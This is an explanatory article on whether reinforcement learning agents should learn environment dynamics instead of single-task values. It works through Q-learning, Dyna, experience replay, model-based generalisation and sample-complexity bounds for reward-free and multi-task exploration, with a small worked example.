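# Should reinforcement learning learn what actions do rather than what one task rewards?

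## What do value learning and dynamics learning each learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A game-playing agent might get a point for each win, and a robot arm might get a point for each object it puts in the right place. The agent must learn to collect as much reward as possible over time, including reward that arrives long after the action that earned it.

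An agent can learn values or dynamics from its experience. A value is a number that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from taking a given action in a given situation. Dynamics describe which situation that action leads to next. Because a value applies only to the reward it was learned from, critics think that training on a single task wastes experience. Defenders reply that modern agents are neural networks, and that their designers can build a prediction of what comes next into the training whenever it helps.

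### The decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s, and the agent picks an action a available in that state. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. The process is called Markov because the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only if the state records it. A transition is one step of experience, consisting of the state, the action and the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

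Later reward counts for less. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, fixes how much less, and the return is the sum of all future rewards after discounting:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full. One step later it counts as 0.9, two steps later as 0.81, and ten steps later as about 0.35.

A small world borrowed from an online discussion of value learning has six states, A to F, and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent has made two trips through it. On the first, it went from A to B to C, where it got +1 and the trip ended. On the second, it went from D to A to E to F and got −1 for entering F. The agent knows no way out of F. No other move gives a reward.

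### Values and the Bellman equation

The Q-function gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that has the right Q-values for the best possible policy needs nothing else to act well, since it can take the action with the largest Q-value in each state. That largest Q-value is the value of the state under that policy.

The Bellman equation ties each of these values to the values one step further on:

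Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best the agent can do from whichever state comes next. Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that the equation is well defined even though Q appears on both sides, and that the optimal Q-values are unique even when several policies are equally good.

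In the small world the equation solves itself if one works backwards from the rewards:

- B to C: 1, the reward itself, because the trip ends there.
- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- E to F: −1. With no known move out of F, nothing follows, and the zero for F's future stands for ignorance rather than for anything the agent has found out about F.
- A to E: 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.
- D to A: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the best known move at A is the one to B.

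### Q-learning, step by step

Given P and R, a computer can solve the Bellman equation by dynamic programming, which recomputes each state's value from its neighbours' values until the numbers stop changing. An agent usually starts without P and R. Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, which he introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, gets to the same values without ever estimating them. That makes it a model-free method; Watkins and Dayan write that agents can use it "without requiring them to build maps". Each round goes like this:

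1. The agent observes its state s and takes some action a.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It looks up its current estimates for the actions available in s′, takes the largest, and forms a target: r + γ max Q(s′, b).
4. It moves its old estimate part of the way to the target: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the value estimate toward its target. The update uses the next state only to look up a stored value, so the agent can discard that state afterward.

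The target in step 3 contains one of the agent's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Learning values by bootstrapping from the next state is temporal-difference learning. On the two trips above, with every estimate starting at 0 and α = 1, the first run through the data changes only the moves that carry a reward: B to C becomes 1 and E to F becomes −1. A to B stays at 0 because B's estimated value was still 0 when the agent updated that move. A second run raises A to B to 0.9 and D to A to 0.81, and lowers A to E to −0.9. Within a single trip, if the agent updates its moves in the order it made them, a reward's effect moves back one link per run. The +1 moved back two links in the second run only because D to A belongs to the later trip, and A to B had already risen to 0.9 by then.

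Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if four conditions hold. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink over time, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The agent must also store its values in a table with one cell for each state-action pair. Watkins and Dayan note that Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways.

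### Learning from actions the agent did not take

Q-learning is an off-policy method. Singh et al. distinguish off-policy algorithms, which may update their values using hypothetical actions, from on-policy algorithms, which use only experience from carrying out some policy. In the small world, the only trip through D ended badly, and the return the agent actually collected from the move D to A was −0.81. SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, builds its target from the action the agent took next, so on these data it settles at −0.81 for that move. Q-learning arrives at +0.81 because its target uses the best known move at A, which the agent discovered on the other trip.

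Combining parts of different trips in this way weakens the objection that value learning uses only what happened on the way to a reward. It also keeps old data useful after the policy has changed, so agents store past transitions and their rewards in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it as well as on the latest step.

Replay makes Q-learning more like learning a model. Watkins and Dayan observed that an agent that remembers its experience can use each step more than once. In the limit of endless reuse, it computes the optimal actions for the sample of the world it has recorded, just as it would by fitting a model to that sample and solving the model. They call the relation between the two approaches "more of a continuum" than a dichotomy. But although the replay buffer stores transitions, plain Q-learning still learns only one number from them for each action in each state,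 and only for one reward.

### What changes with neural networks

A table of Q-values doesn't work when the state is a camera image or a game screen, because the agent will hardly ever see the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs Q-values. Google DeepMind's deep Q-learning used such a network to play Atari 2600 games at expert human level, work that Royal Holloway, University of London, dates to 2014.

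A network has no cells to overwrite. Engineers train it by gradient descent: they define a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is, compute how the loss would change with each weight in the network, and nudge every weight in the direction that lowers it. For Q-learning the loss is the squared gap between the estimate and the target:

L(value) = [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]²

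Training a neural network to estimate values works badly without two repairs, both listed in the survey *Data-driven Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Building Energy Management* (2021). Successive steps of experience are too similar, so engineers train on random samples from a replay buffer. The training target also shifts whenever the weights change, so they compute it with a second copy of the network that they hold fixed for a while. Even with both repairs, the convergence proof for tables does not carry over to neural networks.

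In exchange, a network can combine objectives. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so designers can add any other differentiable loss to the first one, for instance a penalty for predicting the next state wrongly:

L = L(value) + λ L(prediction)

The number λ sets the weight of the added term. With tables, adding it would be pointless, because values and next states are stored in separate cells and updating one does not affect the other. In a network, the two outputs can share most of their layers, so training on prediction changes the features from which the network computes values. Experiments must determine whether this improves the features. But designers of deep agents need not choose between learning values and learning dynamics, even though the textbook division into model-free and model-based methods implies that they must.

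### What a dynamics model stores

A dynamics model, or world model, learns to predict what follows an action. Fitting one is ordinary supervised learning. The input is a state and an action, and the correct answer is the state that came next, which the agent observes at every step. Counting is enough to fit the model when there are few states. Farahmand's *Model-based RL & Decision-Aware Model Learning* estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ as the number of times it did, divided by the number of times the agent tried a in s. If the agent aimed for B ten times from A and slipped to E twice, the model would give B a probability of 0.8 and E a probability of 0.2. For large problems, engineers instead train a neural network to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, or to keep its predictions close to them. The recorded states stay fixed during training,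 whereas the targets in Q-learning change with the learner's own estimates.

McGill University's 2026 lecture *Model-Based RL* distinguishes three kinds of dynamics model for a random world. A distribution model gives the probability of every possible next state, which is hard to represent when states are long lists of numbers. A sample model produces one possible next state at a time. An expectation model gives the average next state, which is easy to learn but blurs the possibilities together. If a corridor leads left half the time and right half the time, the average is the wall in between. In general, these averages can't be chained into a longer forecast.

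In the small world, where nothing is random, the two kinds of knowledge can be shown side by side. The actions are numbered because an agent does not know in advance where each one leads.

| Move | State and action | Value learning stores | Dynamics learning stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to A | D, action 1 | 0.81 | A |
| A to B | A, action 1 | 0.9 | B |
| A to E | A, action 2 | −0.9 | E |
| B to C | B, action 1 | 1 | C |
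| E to F | E, action 1 | −1 | F |

The last column contains no rewards, so if C and F swapped theirs, it would still be correct in every row, while four of the five values would have the wrong sign. But an agent at A can't choose between B and E from that column alone. It also needs a reward function, and many authors count a reward predictor as part of the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a dynamics model as a pair of estimates, one of the transitions and one of the rewards. The McGill lecture treats estimating the rewards as the easy half, a plain regression.

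### Two uses of a model

The first use is planning, or choosing actions by using the model to compute their consequences. Engineers have long done this in model-predictive control. *Driving Reinforcement Learning with Models* (2019) describes how the controller finds, at every time step, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost over the next T steps, given the system's dynamics. It carries out the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction. WebDreamer, an agent that operates websites, works on the same principle. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how a language model proposes some actions, simulates what each would do to the page, and scores the results. The agent then executes the best action and replans from the page it gets.

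In the small world, an agent at D that looks three steps ahead values the route through B at 0.81 and the route through E at −0.81. If it looks only two steps ahead, it values both at zero. Planners with a short horizon therefore often add a learned value for the state where the forecast stops, which brings a Q-function or something similar back into a model-based method.

The second use is to generate practice data. The classic version of this idea is in Richard Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent takes a real step, applies the Q-learning update to it, and stores the outcome in its model. Before the next real step, it makes n more updates using simulated steps. For each one, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, uses the model to predict the reward and next state, and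 applies the same Q-learning update. With n = 0, the procedure is plain Q-learning.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested a related version of Dyna on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. With 100 imagined steps per real one, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without imagined steps, it learned only one more step of the route per trip, working back from the goal as in the earlier example. The order of the imagined steps also affects learning speed. Prioritized sweeping starts from the state whose value has just changed and works backwards through the moves that lead to it. In the small world, it updates B to C, then A to B, then D to A, with no wasted updates. According to the McGill lecture, it often speeds up maze learning by a factor of 5 to 10.

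Sutton also changed the maze halfway through. When he blocked the learned path and opened a longer one, the Dyna-Q agents found the detour after about 800 steps, while the sister version got almost no further reward. When he left the old path alone and opened a shortcut, ordinary Dyna-Q never found it. Its model initially assumed that any untried action earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is, so the agent had no reason to explore. Adding a bonus for actions the agent had not tried for a long time solved this, but slightly reduced reward while the maze stayed the same. Sutton acknowledged that these were tiny worlds in which the agent could see its exact state and keep everything in tables.

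## Why is training on one task's reward said to waste experience?

Critics of single-task training argue that a reward carries little information compared with everything the agent observes, that each update moves value back only one step from the reward, and that learned values become useless when the reward changes. People often treat these as one complaint, but each needs its own test, and the complaint about slow updates is much easier to answer than the one about changing rewards.

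### A few bits against millions

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, popularized the first complaint at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts that he compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

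LeCun's slides *Deep Learning*, from about the same time, estimate how much information each kind of learning gets. A reinforcement learner predicts one number that arrives once in a while, so it gets a few bits for some of its samples. A program that predicts human labels gets between 10 and 10,000 bits per sample, and one that predicts the next frames of a video gets millions. LeCun also cited Geoffrey Hinton's argument that a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections to set and lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, so it needs some 10⁵ constraints per second, which only perception can supply. LeCun concluded that predicting a value function "is not enough".

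Two years later, in another deck called *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2018) also complained about how much experience reinforcement learning needs. Most of the methods he listed needed more than 50 million frames, or 230 hours of play, to match human performance on the median Atari game. The best needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours. He thought that was acceptable in a game but not for a robot, which can't practice faster than real time and may break something while it learns.

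LeCun has since left Meta for AMI Labs, a startup that builds world models. His April 2026 lecture *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) advised researchers to "Abandon Reinforcement Learning" in favour of model-predictive control, a method of planning, acting and replanning that engineers already use. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic (the network that scores situations).

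Yann LeCun also has a newer version of his cake analogy, which compares the data a child sees with the text that trains a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's two million optic nerve fibres each carry about a byte per second, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The model's training text is about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told the audience that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He was still making the comparison with the child in July 2026, at a Paris summit covered in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

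The thin-signal argument has also been applied to language models. The blog post *bits per sample* contrasts pretraining, where the model gets a signal on every token, with reinforcement learning, where it may write tens of thousands of tokens before getting a single reward for passing a test. Trainers also usually exclude tool outputs from the loss. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. On a task the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

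### Plentiful signal and relevant signal

Counting bits can overstate how much experience is wasted by training on reward, because the reward's few bits all bear on the agent's choice, while most of the bits in an observation may not. In the small world of the previous section, the agent at A needs to know whether to go to B or to E, which is one bit. If A were a camera image, it might hold millions of bits, nearly all of them about the walls and the lighting.

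LeCun accepts part of this. He wants world models to predict an abstract summary of the next observation, and says they should not be simulators or video generators. But his training method mostly removes what the network can't predict. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a summary that keeps as much predictable information about the input as possible. A clock on the wall is easy to predict, so it could stay in the summary. The agent needs something like a reward to find out that the clock doesn't matter.

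The bit count on the cake slide also covers only the reward. Q-learning's target includes the value of the next state as well, so the agent can learn even from a move that earns no reward.

According to Synced, DeepMind researchers answered this criticism in 2016 by drawing a cake covered in cherries, to make the point that an agent can have many reward signals. A year later, Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley used the same picture, with Hindsight Experience Replay as his example. This technique treats whatever the agent ended up doing as the goal. A trip that ends at F fails if the agent wanted to reach C, but it still teaches the agent how to reach F. This is a reply to the charge that failed trips are wasted. It also does some of what the critics want, because the extra rewards come from the states that the agent observed.

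A more direct test keeps the agent the same and changes only what it learns to predict. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) comes close to this. In its method, a world model predicts the state after each of several candidate actions, and a critic estimates the chance of success from that state. One experiment replaces the world model and critic with a Q-network that scores the candidates directly, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. On a shared pool of candidates, the world-model version ranked pairs more accurately than the Q-network when the gap in value was large. The proposed explanation is that every executed step shows what an action changed, even in a failed episode. The result is evidence that this extra signal was relevant in those tasks, which counting bits could not have shown.

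### Value moves back one link per update

The second complaint is that learning is slow. LeCun describes reinforcement learning as passing credit for a result back to the individual moves that led to it, and one-step Q-learning does this one move at a time. In the small world, this slows learning when something new turns up.

On a third trip, the agent goes from D to A to E to F, and there it tries a new move. The move leads to a new state, G, which pays +10 and ends the trip. Entering F still costs 1. Working backwards, the correct values are now:

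- F to G: 10.
- E to F: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.
- A to E: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.
- D to A: 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48.

With a learning rate of 1, and with the agent updating each move as it makes it, Q-learning's table looks like this when the trip ends:

| Move | Value before the trip | Correct value now | Q-learning's estimate after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to A | 0.81 | 6.48 | 0.81 |
| A to B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
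| A to E | −0.9 | 7.2 | −0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E to F | −1 | 8 | −1 |
| F to G | none | 10 | 10 |

Only the last row has changed. Q-learning needs three more updates, in this order: E to F, then A to E, then D to A. If it updates A to E first, it copies the old −1 again.

An agent that learns only from its latest step has a worse problem. Back at A, it compares 0.9 for B with −0.9 for E and goes to B. The out-of-date numbers are all on the road it avoids because of them, so an agent that always takes the best-looking action will never correct them. To do so, it has to go to E by accident or through deliberate exploration.

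A planner adds one row, including the reward, to its dynamics model and looks three steps ahead from A. The route through E is worth 0 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2, which is more than 0.9, so the agent takes it on its next trip. The planner still has to pass value back along the chain, but it does this in the model and needs no more trips. Looking only two steps ahead would miss the +10.

The small world comes from an online discussion that began with cases like this one. The person who started it argued that chaining rewards backwards must handle newly found paths badly, and proposed that the agent learn which rewarding states it can reach as well as the total reward. For the move from A to E, the agent would then store −0.9 from F and 8.1 from G, where Q-learning stores only their sum, 7.2. One commenter noted the resemblance to the successor representation, a table of the discounted future visits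 to each state under a fixed policy. Another replied that this was an argument for having a model, which can predict the consequences of a new path without more experience and can be reused for other tasks.

The proposer had a good answer, which was that agents that learn inside a model often learn a value function there too. DreamerV3, for example, trains on imagined rollouts of only 16 steps and relies on a value estimate for everything beyond, so it still has to chain values backwards. The commenter responded that the problem remains but becomes much easier to deal with, because steps in a model take far fewer resources than steps in the world. I think this makes the proposal harder to defend.

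 The richer table obeys the same kind of equation as Q-learning's, so the 8.1 from G also reaches A one link at a time.

### A replay buffer is already a model

The best answer to the complaint about speed is experience replay, which needs no dynamics network. The agent stores the moves from D to A, A to E and E to F in a buffer, along with their rewards. If it replays them in reverse as soon as the trip ends, three updates are enough. Random sampling is slower. If the buffer holds each of the six moves once and the agent draws one at a time, it needs 18 draws on average, six for each link. But it can make those draws without taking another step in the world.

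Longer targets, which add up the rewards from several steps before using a stored value, also help Q-learning. With a three-step target, the value of moving from A to E reaches 7.2 in a single update. But such a target depends on the actions the agent took, so on the second trip it would have given the move from D to A the same −0.81 as SARSA.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, predicted that a learned model that only generates next steps from states already in the replay buffer can at best match replay, and that its errors will usually make it worse than replay. This is because, for a state and action the agent has tried, the buffer already returns what a perfect model would. Consistent with this, a replay agent and a Dyna-Q agent with a learned model improved at a similar rate in a small maze as the number of updates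 per real step increased.

Van Hasselt and colleagues then ran a larger test on 26 Atari games. They compared Rainbow, a Q-learning agent with a replay buffer, with SimPLe, an agent by Kaiser and colleagues that trained its policy only on data from a learned model of the game. Both agents had about 100,000 real interactions per game, or two hours of play. SimPLe drew 15.2 million samples from its model, while Rainbow replayed 3.2 million transitions. The researchers made few changes to the original Rainbow. It now replayed 32 transitions for every real step instead of 8, started replaying sooner, and used targets that covered 20 steps instead of 3.

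Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was roughly 25% ahead after 100,000. It won in 17 of the 26 games. The two agents differed in more than the source of their practice data, so the margin can't be attributed entirely to using replay instead of a learned model. But the result weakened the common view that agents like SimPLe did well because they learned a model. Some of the waste LeCun had complained of a year earlier came from replaying past experience too little.

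A learned model in this role can also do harm that replay doesn't. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states and a single weight w, where the value of state 1 is w and the value of state 2 is 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. When state 1 leads to state 2, the update's target is 1.98w, which is larger than w, so w grows. Updates at state 2 shrink w. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be either one. If the agent samples the two states equally often, w shrinks overall, but if it samples state 1 more than about 68% of the time, w grows without limit.

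Learning can become unstable when the states the agent samples do not match the states its model leads to. Uniform replay of whole episodes avoids this problem, at least for linear value estimates, because the states and transitions come from the same record. A learned model's errors can create the mismatch. Van Hasselt and colleagues add that such instability is possible but not usual, and SimPLe was stable.

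### When a learned model adds something

Replay provides no data about a state that the agent has never visited, and in any rich environment the current state is nearly always new. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expected models to be most useful for choosing the next action. In a maze of four rooms, they let an agent search ahead with a learned model and use Q-values where the search stopped, and deeper search led to faster learning. A mistaken model does less damage when it is used this way. If it predicts a shortcut that isn't there, the agent walks over, finds a wall, and has the data it needs to correct the model.

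They also tried a backward model, which predicts the state and action that might have led to a given state. An error in a backward model changes the value of an imagined state, whereas an error in a forward model changes the value of a real one. In the same four rooms, learning was faster with the backward model than with the forward one. The backward model did about as well as replay early on and slightly worse later.

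A learned model can also help by generalising. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that once crossed a stream on a fallen tree and found food, and another time pushed over a rotten tree and gained nothing. Now it sees a rotten tree beside a stream with food on the far side. Replay gives the agent no reason to push the tree, because the buffer holds no record of doing so here. A model that has learned that pushing a rotten tree makes it fall, whatever lies across the stream, can predict that the tree will form a bridge.

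Value functions generalise too, so it isn't obvious why a dynamics model should generalise better. Young and colleagues prove a theorem that partly explains this for worlds without randomness and with a known reward. Suppose a learner starts with a set of dynamics models it considers possible. It can discard the models that contradict its data and keep the value functions of the rest. Alternatively, it can start with the value functions of all the models and discard only those that violate the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. The second method keeps every value function that the first keeps, and sometimes more, so fitting a model first can rule out more wrong values.

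The two sets are identical if any action might lead anywhere, as in a table. This is true in the small world, where you can't infer anything about E from A, so a learned model can't beat replay there.

To see whether neural networks behave this way, Young and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of data from 3-by-3 mazes. The data always included every possible move in mazes with one wall. The agents were then tested on mazes with two walls, for which they had seen varying amounts of data. One agent learned by replay. The other two practised on rollouts from a learned model, one using one-step rollouts and the other ten-step rollouts. An agent failed if it chose a wrong move in any cell in most of its 30 training runs.

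| Data from the two-wall mazes | Replay | Model, 1-step rollouts | Model, 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves from the farthest cell | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The model had learned that a move depends only on where the agent is and whether a wall is in the way, and it filled in the missing moves correctly. Nobody had built that rule into the network. With no data from the new mazes, even the ten-step model failed, because its rollouts always started from recorded states.

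Young and colleagues also compared agents that gathered their own data, using 30 random seeds for each setting. In random mazes and in a grid where the agent must switch on every button, agents with a simple learned model did better than agents with replay once the task was complex enough. The difference was larger with 100,000 real steps than with a million. Replay did better in another environment that lacked this kind of separable structure.

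Such results need careful interpretation, because a model-based agent can do better when its model is wrong in a helpful way. This happened in their third task, where the agent had to activate the ends of n pipes at the same moment. Random play achieves this with probability 1/nⁿ, or about one in 387 million for nine pipes. Some learned models led to better performance than a perfect copy of the environment because they wrongly predicted a partial reward when only some of the pipes were active, which guided the agent towards activating them all.

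### What survives when the reward moves

The third complaint is that values are specific to one reward. Suppose C and G swap rewards, so that C gives 10 and G gives 1, and nothing else changes.

| Move | Next state | Old value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to A | A | 6.48 | 8.1 |
| A to B | B | 0.9 | 9 |
| A to E | E | 7.2 | −0.09 |
| B to C | C | 1 | 10 |
| E to F | F | 8 | −0.1 |
| F to G | G | 10 | 1 |

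As with the swap in the previous section, the old values are now all wrong, although every next state is still right. An agent that relies on the old values turns towards E.

If the change is unannounced, the planner still makes the mistake once. It goes to G, receives 1 instead of the expected 10, recalculates, and goes to B on the next trip, where it receives 10. Q-learning without replay goes to G three times. The first trip corrects only the value of moving from F to G, the second corrects E to F, and the third corrects A to E, after which B looks better. If the planner's model is updated with the new rewards in advance, it makes no wrong trips.

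Ordinary replay makes the problem worse at first, because the buffer still holds transitions that record a reward of 10 at G. But if the agent can work out the new reward for each stored transition, it can replace the old rewards and learn new values from the same data. The transitions remain usable whether the agent stores them in a buffer or in a network, so it only has to discard the old values.

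Both repairs depend on being able to score a transition under the new reward. *World Action Planner* (2026) compares a robot that learns a dynamics model with one that imitates expert demonstrations, when both must handle many tasks in the same environment. The model-based learner needs less data once there are enough tasks, even if the imitator knows the dynamics perfectly. This advantage comes from being able to score any task's reward while planning, and it disappears if the learner has to estimate each task's reward separately from samples. Even when the learner can score rewards, imitation is the better choice if there are few tasks and the state space is large.

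Experiments on real and simulated control tasks fit the critics' account. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot learned one task from demonstrations and then learned another in the real world. It did about equally well on the second task whether it kept everything it had learned or kept only its dynamics model and its encoder, the network that turns observations into an internal state, and restarted with a random reward, value function and policy. The old value function therefore contributed little. The suggested reason is that the robot plans as it goes, so it can ignore an old policy that no longer suits the task.

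*Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) reports that reusing a world model's parameters also helped on related tasks with similar dynamics, more clearly when the agent moved from an easier task to a harder one. When it moved from a harder task to an easier one, it needed a short period of adjustment on some tasks. The paper compared reuse with training from scratch, so the results show that dynamics transfer but not that values would have transferred worse.

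These tests all, in effect, signal to the agent when one task ends and the next begins. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, finds the same limit in work on agents that first learn without reward. Researchers give the agent a separate reward-free phase, then introduce a reward while the dynamics stay fixed, and the agent uses what it learned. The review found no single agent that keeps learning about its world without reward, retains what it learns within a limited memory, and uses it when a reward appears unannounced.

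## How much more data does it take to learn the dynamics than to solve one task?

Learning an environment's dynamics well enough to reuse them for every later task may take far more experience than solving one task. Theorists have quantified the difference for environments small enough to fit in a table. If only one reward matters, learning a dynamics model need not take any extra experience. If the model must work for any reward chosen afterwards, the experience needed rises by a factor equal to the number of states. A long but finite list of tasks requires an amount much closer to that for a single reward.

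### One reward

The usual setting has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. The agent must, with high probability, find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes this takes. The formulas leave out constants and most logarithmic factors.

An agent that sees the reward while it explores needs about H³SA/ε² episodes. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) proves that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, and *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that matches this when ε is small. Some papers have H² instead of H³ because they assume the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. With H³, the probabilities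 can change from step to step, so the agent has H transition tables to learn.

With S = 1,000 states and A = 10 actions, there are SA = 10,000 Q-values for each step. A dynamics table has S²A = 10 million entries, because it needs a probability for every possible next state. A learner that fills in the larger table still doesn't need more data, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026). Methods that estimate the transitions and then plan reach the best possible sample complexity whether the agent can query a simulator at any state, explores for itself, or has only recorded data. They do so even with far too little data to estimate the 10 million probabilities accurately. A planner needs the average value of the next state, and errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel in that average.

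Plain Q-learning can need more samples than the optimum. With a simulator and a discount factor γ, the optimum is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, while *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a hard example on which Q-learning needs SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²). At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times as many. A refinement called variance reduction removes this extra factor, but Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether model-free methods can be optimal in every regime and still use little memory.

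### Every possible reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked what it costs to explore with no reward at all and then handle whatever reward turns up. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies that get there as often as possible.
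2. It runs a random mixture of these policies and records the transitions.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When someone names a reward, it plans with the estimated probabilities and collects no more data.

States that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability don't matter, because they barely affect the total reward.

Jin and colleagues proved that H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough and that any algorithm needs at least H²S²A/ε². Ménard and colleagues lowered the upper bound to H³S²A/ε², and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) raised the lower bound to match it, for transitions that may change from step to step. In the example, S²A is 10 million, which is 1,000 times the factor for one known reward.

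The lower bound of Jin and colleagues also shows where the extra S comes from. In the core of their construction, the agent makes one move from a starting state and lands in one of many roughly equally likely end states, and the reward depends only on where it lands. This is like rolling a 1,000-sided die with a payout on each face. Suppose the payouts are fixed beforehand, with 1 on half the faces and 0 on the rest. The agent then needs to estimate only the average payout, which takes about 16 rolls for a typical error of 0.1, however many faces there are.

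If someone picks the payouts after seeing the agent's estimates, they can put 1 on every face whose probability the agent has overestimated and 0 on the rest. The errors then add up instead of cancelling, and the agent needs about 16,000 rolls to keep the error at 0.1. Each state-action pair has its own die, so the total number of rolls grows with SA times S.

The extra factor of S therefore comes from randomness. An agent that knows its world is deterministic can learn all the dynamics by trying each of the 10,000 moves once, and then plan for any reward.

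### A list of N rewards

Designers usually have a list of tasks, and few need an agent that can handle rewards chosen to exploit its errors. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that log N × H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough for N tasks that are unknown during exploration.

| What the agent must be able to solve | Episodes that suffice | Factor from S = 1,000 and A = 10 |
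|---|---|---|
| One reward, seen while exploring | H³SA/ε² | 10,000 |
| N rewards, unseen while exploring | log N × H⁵SA/ε² | 10,000 × log N |
| Every possible reward | H³S²A/ε² | 10,000,000 |

For a million tasks, the logarithm is about 14, so the factor is 140,000. Learning each task from scratch would multiply the 10,000 by N instead, reaching 10 million at 1,000 tasks.

The logarithm appears because the chance of badly misjudging any one set of payouts falls exponentially with the number of rolls, so guarding against many sets at once takes only a few more rolls. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to put 0 or 1 on 1,000 faces, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to the number of faces, so covering them all brings back the extra S. Zhang and colleagues point out that the lower bound for reward-free exploration depends on exponentially many rewards.

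Their algorithm, UCBZero, is a form of Q-learning. While exploring, it sets every reward to zero and adds a bonus that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in a state. Q-learning updates pass these bonuses back to earlier states, so the agent heads for actions it has seldom tried, even when they are several steps away. Afterwards, for each task, the agent adds that task's rewards to the recorded steps and runs Q-learning over them. Neither phase builds a dynamics model. So the critics are right that an agent should collect data with many tasks in mind, but when the states and actions fit in a table, the agent can do this without storing the dynamics. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues even prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) that Q-values for enough different goals determine the transitions.

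Zhang and colleagues also proved that the factor log N is unavoidable in their setting, where the agent sees only samples of each task's reward. Their proof uses a world whose dynamics the agent already knows, so the factor comes from having to learn N reward functions.

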